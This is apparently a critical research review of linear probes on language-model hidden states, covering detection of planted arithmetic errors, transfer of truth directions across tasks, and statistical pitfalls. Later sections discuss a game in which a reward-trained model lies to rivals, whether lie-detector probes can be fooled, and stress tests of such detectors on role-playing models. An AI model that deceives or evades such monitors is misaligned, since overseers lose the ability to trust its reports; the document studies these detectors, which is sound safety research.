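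Goel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They ran Qwen3-4B normally and in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the probing experiment, each problem appears in a clean version, a corrupted version, and a corrupted version that also asks the model how confident it is. The results refer to 258 traces per model, which would be 86 problems in three versions. The accuracies reported for Qwen3-4B fit this number, since 25 and 24 out of 86 round to 29.1% and 27.9%.

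### Detection and failure prediction

The researchers recorded the hidden states at every layer, including the embeddings at layer 0. They summarised each context both by the hidden state at its last token and by the average over all its tokens. They fitted a logistic probe to each layer and summary, scored it by five-fold cross-validation and kept the layer with the highest AUROC. For comparison, they computed six measures of the model's uncertainty about its output, such as the entropy of its next-token probabilities.

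| Model | Best layer (last token) | Detection, last token | Detection, average | Failure prediction | Detection by best output measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 of 28 | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22 of 36 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 of 36 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 19 of 36 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

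Detection here means scoring a corrupted context higher than a clean one. To predict failures, Goel and colleagues applied the same probe to the corrupted contexts only. They counted a case as a failure, or "degraded", if the model answered correctly in the clean context and wrongly in the corrupted one.

Choosing the best layer on the same folds used to compute the score inflates the score slightly, but this cannot explain detection scores so close to 1. The five rows are not all independent confirmations, because the two Qwen3-4B settings share their weights. Their scores are identical to the last reported digit in both of the study's robustness tests.

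### What the tokens alone reveal

On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe that averages over all tokens already reaches an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0. No layer has processed anything yet, so this AUROC can't reflect any checking by the model. Averaging discards the order of the tokens, so the probe in effect gives each token a fixed score and averages these scores.

Goel and colleagues offer a different explanation, that averaging collects information from tokens that come "after the corruption has already been processed somewhere within the network". This may be true at later layers, but at layer 0 a token's vector depends only on the token itself. They support their explanation with a plot of the probe's score as the average takes in more tokens. That plot uses the best layer for averaged states, where the network has already done a lot of processing, so it doesn't explain the result at layer 0.

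Several of the planted errors could change the token counts in a regular way. A unit error replaces one unit word with another, and a tenfold error adds a zero. The templates draw their numbers from fixed lists, so some wrong values may rarely occur in clean contexts. The embeddings also carry information about size. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that purpose-built probes can recover a number's value from its embedding with very high accuracy.

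A layer-0 probe cannot check the arithmetic. It scores the corrupted version of the 3 × 3 problem above the clean one only if it scores the token "6" above "9". If another problem has 6 as the right answer and 9 as the planted one, the scores must be in the opposite order. The probe can therefore succeed on most pairs only if some tokens are more common in corrupted contexts across the dataset.

At the last token, every model's probe scores exactly 0.500 at layer 0. Goel and colleagues conclude from this that the signal comes from computation, not token identity. But a probe on the last token's embedding always scores 0.500 if all the contexts end with the same token.

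One layer later, the last-token score rises by between 0.38 and 0.41, to about 0.9. Goel and colleagues consider this jump unusually clean and leave open whether an attention head that detects inconsistent tokens is responsible. A simpler explanation may be that the first attention layer copies a rough average of the earlier tokens to the last position. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that some heads in the lower layers of BERT, an older language model, attend broadly and output roughly a "bag-of-vectors representation" of the sentence. Similar behavior in the first layer of these models would explain why the last token scores about as well as the averaged embeddings.

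The third version of each problem may give the probe another cue. It is also labelled "error", and it includes a request for a confidence rating, which is absent from every clean context. Goel and colleagues call the ordinary corrupted version their primary condition for probing, but they also describe detection as a test "across all records". If the probe's data included the third version, the probe could recognise half of the errors from the request alone. Even if it guessed on the other half, its AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

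The six output measures do not address any of this, because they measure how uncertain the model is about its next words. A model can continue confidently from a wrong number that a word-counting classifier would easily flag. Yuan et al. and Subhnil et al. compared their probes with classifiers that use the text. The closest baseline of this kind in this experiment is the averaged layer-0 probe, which scored 0.91, compared with 0.587 for the best output measure on the same model.

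### What the later layers add

The hidden states contain more than token counts. In the same analysis of Qwen2.5-3B, the averaged probe's score rises from about 0.91 at layer 0 to 0.986 at layer 27, so the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order falls from about 9% to 1.4%. The model must have combined tokens in a way that helps separate the two versions. It might have checked the calculation or encoded something simpler, such as which number follows which sign.

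In *The Validation Gap* (2025), Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues studied how four small models, including Llama-3.2-3B, recognise planted errors in sums such as "5 + 8 = 16". They estimated how much each connection inside a model affects whether it calls a solution valid or invalid. All four models relied heavily on "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower to middle layers that check whether the numbers in a solution match on the surface. The models computed the sum mainly in higher layers, after this check.

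A probe could therefore detect a mismatch between numbers before the model has worked out the right answer. This is compatible with the experiment by Goel and colleagues, in which the best last-token layers were between 39% and 64% of the way through the network. The evidence is indirect because the two studies use different problems. If a solution states 13 and then concludes with 16, a surface comparison of the two numbers can find the mismatch, but if the planted error is in the first answer, the text may contain no second answer to compare it with.

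### New problems and unseen error types

Ordinary cross-validation can put the clean version of a problem in the training data and its corrupted version in the test data. Goel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with all versions of each problem in the same fold. The AUROC changed by at most 0.003 for any model.

They were guarding against inflated scores, but a random split of paired examples can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset in which each example has a version with a conflict and one without. Under a random split, a test example is a near-copy of a training example with the opposite label, and a probe at layer 8 was only 24.4% accurate, well below chance. Its accuracy was 56% when the researchers kept each pair on the same side of the split.

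Grouping by problem prevents the probe from recognising particular problems. But problems from the same 12 templates still appear on both sides of the split, so regularities that run through the whole dataset remain. If corrupted contexts tend to contain certain numbers or units, the probe can learn this from one set of problems and use it on another.

In a second, more direct test for such cues, Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four error types and tested it on the fifth. The probe's AUROC was 1.00 in every model for unit errors and tenfold errors, and at least 0.987 for wrong percentages. It ranged from 0.930 to 1.00 for wrong operators and from 0.916 to 0.992 for answers that were one too high. This last result is the best evidence against a purely superficial signal, because adding one leaves the number plausible and about the same size.

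Different error types can still share a cue. For example, tenfold errors and some unit errors both produce unusually large numbers, so a probe trained on one could detect the other from the size of the number. Running this test on the averaged embeddings would show how much of the transfer comes from the tokens.

The clean examples may also be a problem, because the study states that clean traces "are pooled across splits". If this means the same clean traces were used for training and testing, the test scores are too high. A few hundred training examples in 2,048 or more dimensions are far below Cover's limit, so the probe can fit its training examples perfectly and give the clean ones very low error scores. New corrupted examples would then tend to score higher than these clean ones even if the hidden states carried no error signal.

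### The failure score

The near-chance scores for failure prediction come from a probe that Goel and colleagues trained only on detection. Suppose the hidden state has one coordinate that is 1 when the context contains a planted error and another that is 1 when the model will be misled by it. The detection probe uses the first coordinate, which has the same value for all corrupted contexts, so its failure AUROC is 0.5. A probe on the second coordinate would score 1. The near-chance scores therefore show that the detection direction does not predict the outcome, but the hidden states may still contain information about it. Probes trained on the model's own correctness, such as those of Yuan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, can predict it well.

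The label also leaves out some wrong final answers. Under the paper's formula, a problem the model gets wrong in both contexts counts as not degraded, because the planted error did not change the outcome. Without thinking mode, the models answered only 23% to 31% of the clean problems correctly. In thinking mode, Qwen3-4B was right in 11 of the 86 clean contexts and in 1 of the corrupted ones. So the test compared 10 or 11 degraded cases with 75 or 76 others, and all but one of those others also had a wrong answer in the corrupted context.

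With so few degraded cases, the failure scores are imprecise. Dowding and Haufe (2018), in *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics*, give the variance of an AUROC at chance for *m* cases of one kind and *n* of the other. The standard error is its square root:

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)].

For 11 degraded cases and 75 others, the standard error is √(87/9,900), or about 0.09, so the 95% interval around the score of 0.50 runs from about 0.32 to 0.68.

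The number of degraded cases is less certain for Qwen3-4B without thinking. The model was right 25 times in clean contexts and 24 times in corrupted ones, but it may have lost several correct answers and gained others, so anywhere from 1 to 25 cases could be degraded. Even with 25, the standard error would be 0.07 and the interval around 0.47 would extend to about 0.61. Goel and colleagues report that accuracy usually falls by 4 to 8 points, a net loss of three to seven correct answers. If the models lost only that many, the standard error is between 0.11 and 0.17.

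The five scores together are more informative than any one of them. They average 0.50, so the detection probe is unlikely to be a good predictor of degradation in all the models. It could still be a weak predictor, or a stronger one in a single model.

Some of the reported scores may be placeholders. In thinking mode, three of the output measures have a failure AUROC of exactly 0.500. Continuous measures would rarely all produce this value, but a program might fill it in when it cannot compute the AUROC. The AUROC would be impossible to compute if the test included only problems that the model solved in the clean context and the model then failed all of them in the corrupted context. The probe's failure score of 0.50 in thinking mode would then be uninformative too.

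### Thinking mode

Turning on thinking mode barely changed Qwen3-4B's detection score, but the model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 12.8% in clean contexts and from 27.9% to 1.2% in corrupted ones. Goel and colleagues interpret this to mean that the encoding persists while the model's output gets worse. The stable detection score is unsurprising if the probe uses hidden states from the prompt, which the model computes before it writes any reasoning.

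The fall in accuracy may have little to do with errors. In thinking mode, the replies to corrupted contexts averaged only 89.5 tokens. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how limits on output tokens affect such reasoning in a related model, Qwen3-8B. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model hit the limit on 98.6% of GSM8K problems in thinking mode and answered 18.0% correctly, compared with 87.5% without thinking. With 512 tokens, the replies that finished in time were right 99% of the time. If Goel and colleagues used a short limit, many of the wrong answers may be replies that were cut off before reaching an answer.

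A token limit alone would not explain why accuracy was lower in corrupted contexts than in clean ones. The model may detect the wrong value and spend more tokens rechecking it, so that it reaches the limit more often. The lower accuracy would then be a sign that the model had reacted to the error. Comparing the written reasoning in the two contexts, with a limit high enough for the model to finish, would test this.

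### Whether the models stay silent

Without thinking mode, none of the 258 replies from each model expressed doubt. When asked to rate their confidence, the models almost always chose values at the two ends of the scale, and answers with the lowest ratings were wrong about as often as those with the highest. Goel and colleagues had also predicted before the experiment that a probe signal lasting over many steps would predict failure better than a single high peak, but neither measure distinguished degraded cases from the others.

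These findings show that the models gave no unprompted warning and that their ratings were uninformative. Rating one's own final answer is different from judging an earlier step. Bertolazzi and colleagues had models complete a statement on whether a short solution was valid. In pairs where the faulty version had a wrong sum, Llama-3.2-3B judged both versions correctly 88% of the time. Their problems were much simpler, but the same model can evidently report some planted errors when prompted to.

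### Three interventions

Goel and colleagues also tested whether the probe could help to correct the final answer. When its score passed a threshold, they applied one of three policies:

- **Reprompt** adds an instruction to recheck the work.
- **Replace-prior** has the model write the previous step again and puts the new version in place of the old one.
- **Branch-and-pick** samples several versions of the next step and keeps the one with the lowest error score.

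The table gives the results for 65 corrupted traces on Qwen2.5-3B. A rescued case changes from wrong to right, and a broken case from right to wrong.

| Error type | Cases | Replace-prior: rescued / broken | Branch-and-pick: rescued / broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| One too high | 13 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong operator | 16 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
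| Wrong percentage | 11 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| All | 65 | 21 / 16 | 4 / 1 |

Reprompting rescued no cases and broke none. The paper's abstract describes both reprompting and replace-prior as breaking about as many answers as they rescue, but that description fits only replace-prior. On Llama-3.1-8B, branch-and-pick rescued four cases and broke none, and Goel and colleagues call it the safest policy.

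These differences are too small to rank the policies. For replace-prior, McNemar's statistic is (21 − 16)²/37 = 0.7, below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. If rescues and breaks were equally likely, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight, so the result on Llama-3.1-8B is weak evidence of safety. The experiment is also a weak test of the probe's value as a monitor. The probe fired on 96% to 100% of corrupted traces, so a policy that always intervened would have done almost the same on these cases.

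Replace-prior gives some evidence about whether the detected signal causes wrong answers. After the model rewrote the earlier step, the probe fired on only 32% to 39% of the traces, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction is not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers. But the models also failed most of the clean problems, so removing a planted error could not be expected to fix most answers. Replacing a step also changes the text and everything the model computes from it, so the result cannot isolate the effect of one direction.

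Goel and colleagues state this limit in their discussion: "We claim decodability, not causation". They leave experiments that change the hidden states to future work. Elsewhere they make a stronger claim, that the information "does not propagate" into the model's outputs or later behaviour. Neither the probe's detection score nor its failure score can establish whether the model uses the information.

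## Whether one error direction works across tasks

Goel and colleagues' probes detected error types missing from their training data, but all the problems came from the same 12 arithmetic templates. If a model represents "this is wrong" along the same direction in every task, a probe that finds that direction in false sums should also detect false statements about geography and programs that fail their tests. A probe that learned a cue specific to its training set, such as an unusually large number, should fail on these other tasks.

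### Three tests of transfer

The most direct test is to train a probe on one dataset, freeze its weights and use it to score examples from another. AUROC suits this test because a uniform shift in the new dataset's hidden states changes every score by the same amount, so their order stays the same. An AUROC far below 0.5 means the scores carry information about errors but rank the examples backwards.

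Researchers can also train a separate probe on each dataset and compare the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A low cosine can be misleading, because a probe also puts weight on coordinates that hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

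w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the coordinates vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine is −0.6, but the cosine weighted by variance is 96/104, or about 0.92, because the second coordinate barely affects either probe's score.

In tests on pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Ying and colleagues leave the reason open, but the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of these probes was trained on that dataset and classifies it almost perfectly, so if the other probe's scores correlate strongly with its scores, the other probe will also classify the data well.

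A third test is to train a probe on many datasets and score it on one that was left out. A probe trained on all the datasets can detect errors in new examples from each, even if the different kinds of error have no variable in common. For example, if errors in one dataset change only the first coordinate and errors in another change only the second, a probe with weights (1, 1) detects both.

| Outcome | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
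|---|---|---|
| A frozen probe works on a new dataset | A shared error variable | A cue common to both datasets, such as difficulty |
| A frozen probe fails | Separate variables, or a local cue | Too few or too uniform training examples |
| Two directions have a low cosine | Separate variables | Coordinates that hardly vary |
| A probe trained on many datasets works on one left out | A shared error variable | A cue common to all of them |
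| A probe trained on all datasets works on all | The error is decodable in each | A sum of separate directions |

### Negated sentences

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Networks trained on several subjects also worked on a subject they had not seen, according to the survey in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with negated sentences and found that accuracy fell by roughly 20%. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used linear probes and concluded that sufficiently large models compute the truth of statements and represent it linearly.

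Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation for the failure on negations in 2024. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. On their account, truth shifts the hidden state by

τg + τp q,

where g is a general truth direction and q is one that reverses with negation. In affirmative sentences, *p* is always 1, so a mean-difference probe points along g + q. If g and q are perpendicular, its score for a negated sentence is τ(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²), apart from a constant. When q is the longer vector, the probe ranks every negated sentence backwards. Training on both kinds of sentence cancels q and leaves g.

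*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* tested this account at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new sentences of that kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but worked well in the middle layers. At layer 7, q explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and g about 10%. The shares were about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and g dominated in later layers. The two directions therefore seem to describe a stage in the model's processing, so a conclusion based on one layer may not hold a few layers later.

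This complicates the argument in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) that weak models, not the probes, cause failures on negation. The researchers trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But the researchers tested only one layer per model, and the layer they chose for Llama-2-7B clearly separated true from false on only one topic. They also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

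Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements transferred further. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and trivia questions. The signal came from the model's training, since probes on a randomly initialised copy scored 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

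The statement probes generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself. The MMLU probes may have been badly fitted, because they had only about 3,990 training examples for 4,096 coordinates, which is below Cover's limit. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that simple statements reveal a purer truth direction.

### Difficulty and prompts

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Some statements required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on two-city versions scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained a signal that the first probe missed.

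The results for arithmetic were similar. A probe trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on new ones. Failure to transfer to such a task is hardly evidence of a separate direction, because there is little signal to find. Harder statements are also longer, so length may contribute to the failures.

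Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement changed the probe directions. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, yet transfer from arithmetic to facts improved. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to facts without the question, but averaged 0.96 at layer 25 with it. The question makes the model compute an answer at the token where the probe is applied, so the shared direction may encode that answer.

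### Wrong answers on different tasks

Transfer is less reliable when the label is whether the model's own answer is wrong. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on four models and ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. The probes worked best at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct, they scored 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best baseline that used the model's output scores.

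Most probes also scored above 0.5 on the other datasets, but they rarely beat the output baseline except between tasks that need similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall. Bhandari and colleagues' probes likewise kept some of their performance when applied across factual question datasets. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific truth signals and no universal one.

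Two scoring choices affect this conclusion. Orgad and colleagues reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 − AUROC to allow for signals that reverse. This number can't fall below 0.5, so values slightly above 0.5 are not evidence of transfer. They also subtracted the baseline's score from the probe's, which can hide a real contribution, as Hewitt and colleagues point out.

Azizian and colleagues compared the directions of probes for Qwen 2.5 7B, as well as their scores, across seven datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and transfer worked mainly between similar question-answering tasks. The researchers call the directions nearly orthogonal, which overstates the result. In the model's 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.4 would be considerable overlap.

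Azizian and colleagues' tests with several datasets are stronger evidence. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. They then used the seventh dataset to find the best combination of the six separate directions, but this also did worse than the probe trained on that dataset. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, as one would expect if it had combined separate directions.

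### Training on more datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had more success with joint training. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, they trained a probe on more than 40 datasets and found enough transfer to support the hypothesis that one boundary may separate correct from incorrect outputs in general. According to Ying and colleagues, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% accuracy on others, while the jointly trained probe transferred well across tasks. Azizian and colleagues may not have obtained the same result because they used only six datasets.

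*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also attributes failures to the probe's direction. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval. Probes retrained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. The 0.99 score shows that HaluEval's labels are decodable, but the probes could be relying on a cue specific to that dataset. Training on several datasets improved transfer for all five instruction-tuned models tested, which is stronger evidence for common structure. For Qwen2-7B, the gain was 31 percentage points on one dataset and 28 on another.

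Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific truth directions coexist. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements were labelled as lies. A perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 under that labelling, so a low score on that dataset is not evidence that a probe fails to detect literal truth.

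Ying and colleagues found that one probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They infer that general directions exist even where a probe trained on one dataset fails on another. They acknowledge that a general direction might be a superposition of specific ones, in which case it would not be a single variable. When they removed the general directions from the hidden states, new probes still classified the kind of statement they were trained on but were near chance on other kinds.

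### When truth coincides with another variable

When a probe's training set contains only "larger than" statements, the labels "true" and "the first number is bigger" always match. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

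Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The first coordinate of the hidden state holds the bit, as 1 or −1, and the second holds the answer the task prescribes, as 2 or −2. With allies the two always have the same sign, so the training data contain only (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and regularised logistic regression gives weights proportional to (1, 2). If the training data include rivals, the second weight becomes zero.

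| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Hidden state | Score after training on allies | Score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The ally-trained probe is perfect on allies, but on rivals its AUROC is 0 for the secret bit and 1 for the prescribed answer. These two values always sum to 1 because the labels are opposites. The first coordinate still holds the secret bit on rivals, though a researcher might conclude that the model had hidden it from the probe. If the coordinate holding the bit were the stronger of the two, the same procedure would produce a probe that works on rivals.

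Jayabahu found both outcomes in real models. Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward to play the game, lied to rivals every time. The ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, and a probe trained on both groups scored 1.000, though it had about twice as many training examples. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and in those models the ally-trained probe scored 0.815 and 0.969.

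The prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may have used a stored copy of it. When Gemma instead had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This makes simple copying less likely.

Negation creates the same kind of problem. The labels "the statement is true" and "the city belongs to the named country" match in affirmative sentences about cities but are opposites in negated ones. Personas are another case. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, whose beliefs contradict the facts. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same persona.

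Aliasing also affects comparisons between separately trained probes. Jayabahu trained a new probe on ally conversations for each of 14 system prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B, and the probes' AUROCs on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe from a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 prompts. On the prompt with the largest gap, both probes classified every ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Most of the apparent difference between prompts therefore came from fitting a new probe for each one.

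### Code on a new benchmark

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested transfer on programs that two models wrote for LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries. Each model also judged whether its own programs were correct by answering "Yes" or "No". Linear probes on the hidden state just before this answer predicted either whether the program passed its tests or whether the model's verdict was right. The table gives their AUROCs.

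| Model and label | Trained and tested on LiveCodeBench | Same training, tested on BigCodeBench | Trained and tested on BigCodeBench | Same training, tested on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, program | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| gpt-oss-20b, program | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, verdict | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 |
| gpt-oss-20b, verdict | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 |

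The program probes transferred, but mostly by detecting which problems were hard for the model. On problems in Python, C++ and Java, a probe on Qwen3-Coder's hidden state before the model had written any code scored 0.891, about the same as a probe on the finished program. When Campos and colleagues trained on one language and tested on another, every method scored only 0.58 to 0.64 at ranking programs for the same problem. The model's own probability of "Yes", which needs no training, did about as well as the transferred probes on BigCodeBench and better on LiveCodeBench.

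The verdict probes fell to about chance. For gpt-oss, this may be because the probe detected little more than whether the model was about to answer "Yes" or "No". In one split of the data, 80% of gpt-oss's LiveCodeBench programs passed but it accepted only 45%, which implies that about 89% of its "Yes" verdicts and only 27% of its "No" verdicts were right. On BigCodeBench, the figures imply 59% for "Yes" and 64% for "No". A classifier that knew only the verdict would have an AUROC of about 0.81 on LiveCodeBench and 0.47 on BigCodeBench, close to the probe's 0.829 and 0.478. This can't explain Qwen3-Coder's 0.699 on LiveCodeBench, where its two verdicts were about equally reliable.

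Campos and colleagues also tried probes restricted to six dimensions, which they chose because swapping their values between two inputs tends to swap the model's verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, the restricted probe predicted verdict correctness in a new programming language with an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe. Probes restricted to six random dimensions did no better than the ordinary probe. For gpt-oss, the restricted probe had no advantage over the ordinary one (0.646 compared with 0.668).

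### False statements and the model's own wrong answers

Much of the evidence for a general truth direction comes from statements that researchers wrote. A one-layer transformer studied by Ravfogel and colleagues learned to separate true text from false, which gives a reason to expect a shared signal in such text. But researchers can choose falsehoods that the model would never produce, such as "The city of Paris is in Germany", while the model often assigns a high probability to its own wrong answers. If it has learned the wrong birth year for an author, a probe that detects what the model treats as true should score that year as true.

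Evidence about statements therefore applies to a model's own answers mainly when the model has information against an answer but gives it anyway. This can happen when software samples an unlikely word. Bao and colleagues tested their statement probe on 20 sampled answers per trivia question from Llama-3.1-8B. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and accuracy rose from 55% overall to 64% among the accepted ones. These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were right, so the probe was informative, but it also accepted about 65% of the wrong answers. They did not compare the probe with the model's output probabilities or with the difficulty of the questions.

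Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether a model's answer is wrong from whether the model judges it wrong. Four models answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors. For each question, Lu kept one right and one wrong answer and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept only confident judgements and took the hidden state at the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it. Correctness and self-judgement usually agree, so an ordinary correctness probe cannot distinguish them. The informative cases are right answers that the model judges wrong and wrong answers that it judges right.

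A mean-difference probe trained on correctness in one subject and tested on the other usually ranked wrong answers the model endorsed as more correct than right answers the model rejected. This happened in 57% to 87% of pairs across all eight combinations of model and transfer. Lu then estimated one direction for correctness and one for self-judgement, averaging each variable's effect over both values of the other. Where the two variables conflicted, the self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement in the new subject with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441, all below chance.

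These results come from selected conflicting cases, so they do not mean that correctness probes usually fail. They also do not prove that the models lack a separate correctness signal. Lu reduced self-judgement to yes or no, but a model may endorse right answers more strongly than wrong ones. If so, the estimated correctness direction would still contain some self-judgement, which could explain why it ranked the conflicting cases backwards.

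## From a separating plane to a feature

A probe that works on only one dataset, or that tracks the model's own assessment of its answer, can still separate its examples almost perfectly. Saying that a model "linearly represents" errors must therefore mean more than that a flat boundary separates the wrong cases from the right ones. Researchers have defined this stronger claim in several ways, and each definition requires different evidence.

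### What a boundary leaves open

Suppose a hidden state has a single coordinate h that can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the corresponding labels are 0, 0, 1 and 1. A threshold at h = 2.5 separates the labels perfectly, but the label is not a linear function of the state. If wh + b is 0 at both h = 1 and h = 2, it is 0 everywhere, so it is wrong at 3 and 4. The best-fitting straight line, 0.4h − 0.5, gives −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. These scores are in the right order, but they still need a threshold, such as 0.5, to turn them into the labels.

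*Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (Quigley, 2026) compared separation with exact readout on GloVe and word2vec, two older sets of word vectors. For most properties, a flat boundary separated the words that had the property from those that did not. No property had a linear function plus a constant that returned exactly 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. Exact values turn logic into arithmetic, because the product of two of them is 1 only if both properties hold. Scores such as 0.7 and 1.1 must first pass through a threshold. A neuron in an MLP can apply one, so a model could still use a signal that is only separable.

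A boundary also does not determine how an error changes the hidden state. Suppose the correct version of one problem produces the state (0, 0) and the wrong version produces (1, 5). For a second problem, the correct version produces (0, 5) and the wrong version produces (1, 0). A threshold of 0.5 on the first coordinate separates right from wrong. But the error shifts the first problem's state by (1, 5) and the second's by (1, −5), which have a cosine similarity of −0.92. The part these shifts share, (1, 0), accounts for only 1/26 of the squared length of each.

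In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) found a milder form of this in image models. They measured how a model's representation shifts when the number shown changes from two to three in pictures of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. In a model trained on category labels, the shifts for one kind of picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 to 0.59 with a direction estimated from the same kind, but at most 0.05 with a direction estimated from another kind. In SigLIP, which was trained on images and captions, the averages were 0.65 to 0.86 within a kind and 0.17 to 0.54 between kinds.

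Across 46 models, the shift was detectably consistent within every kind of picture, but in only 47% of the comparisons between kinds. The result within kinds is weak, because almost any difference between the average "two" and the average "three" would pass the test. Similarly, wrong sums and wrong capital cities could each have a consistent direction, but not the same one.

### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

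The hypothesis that models represent features as directions became popular through a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. In their survey, Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods, including probes.

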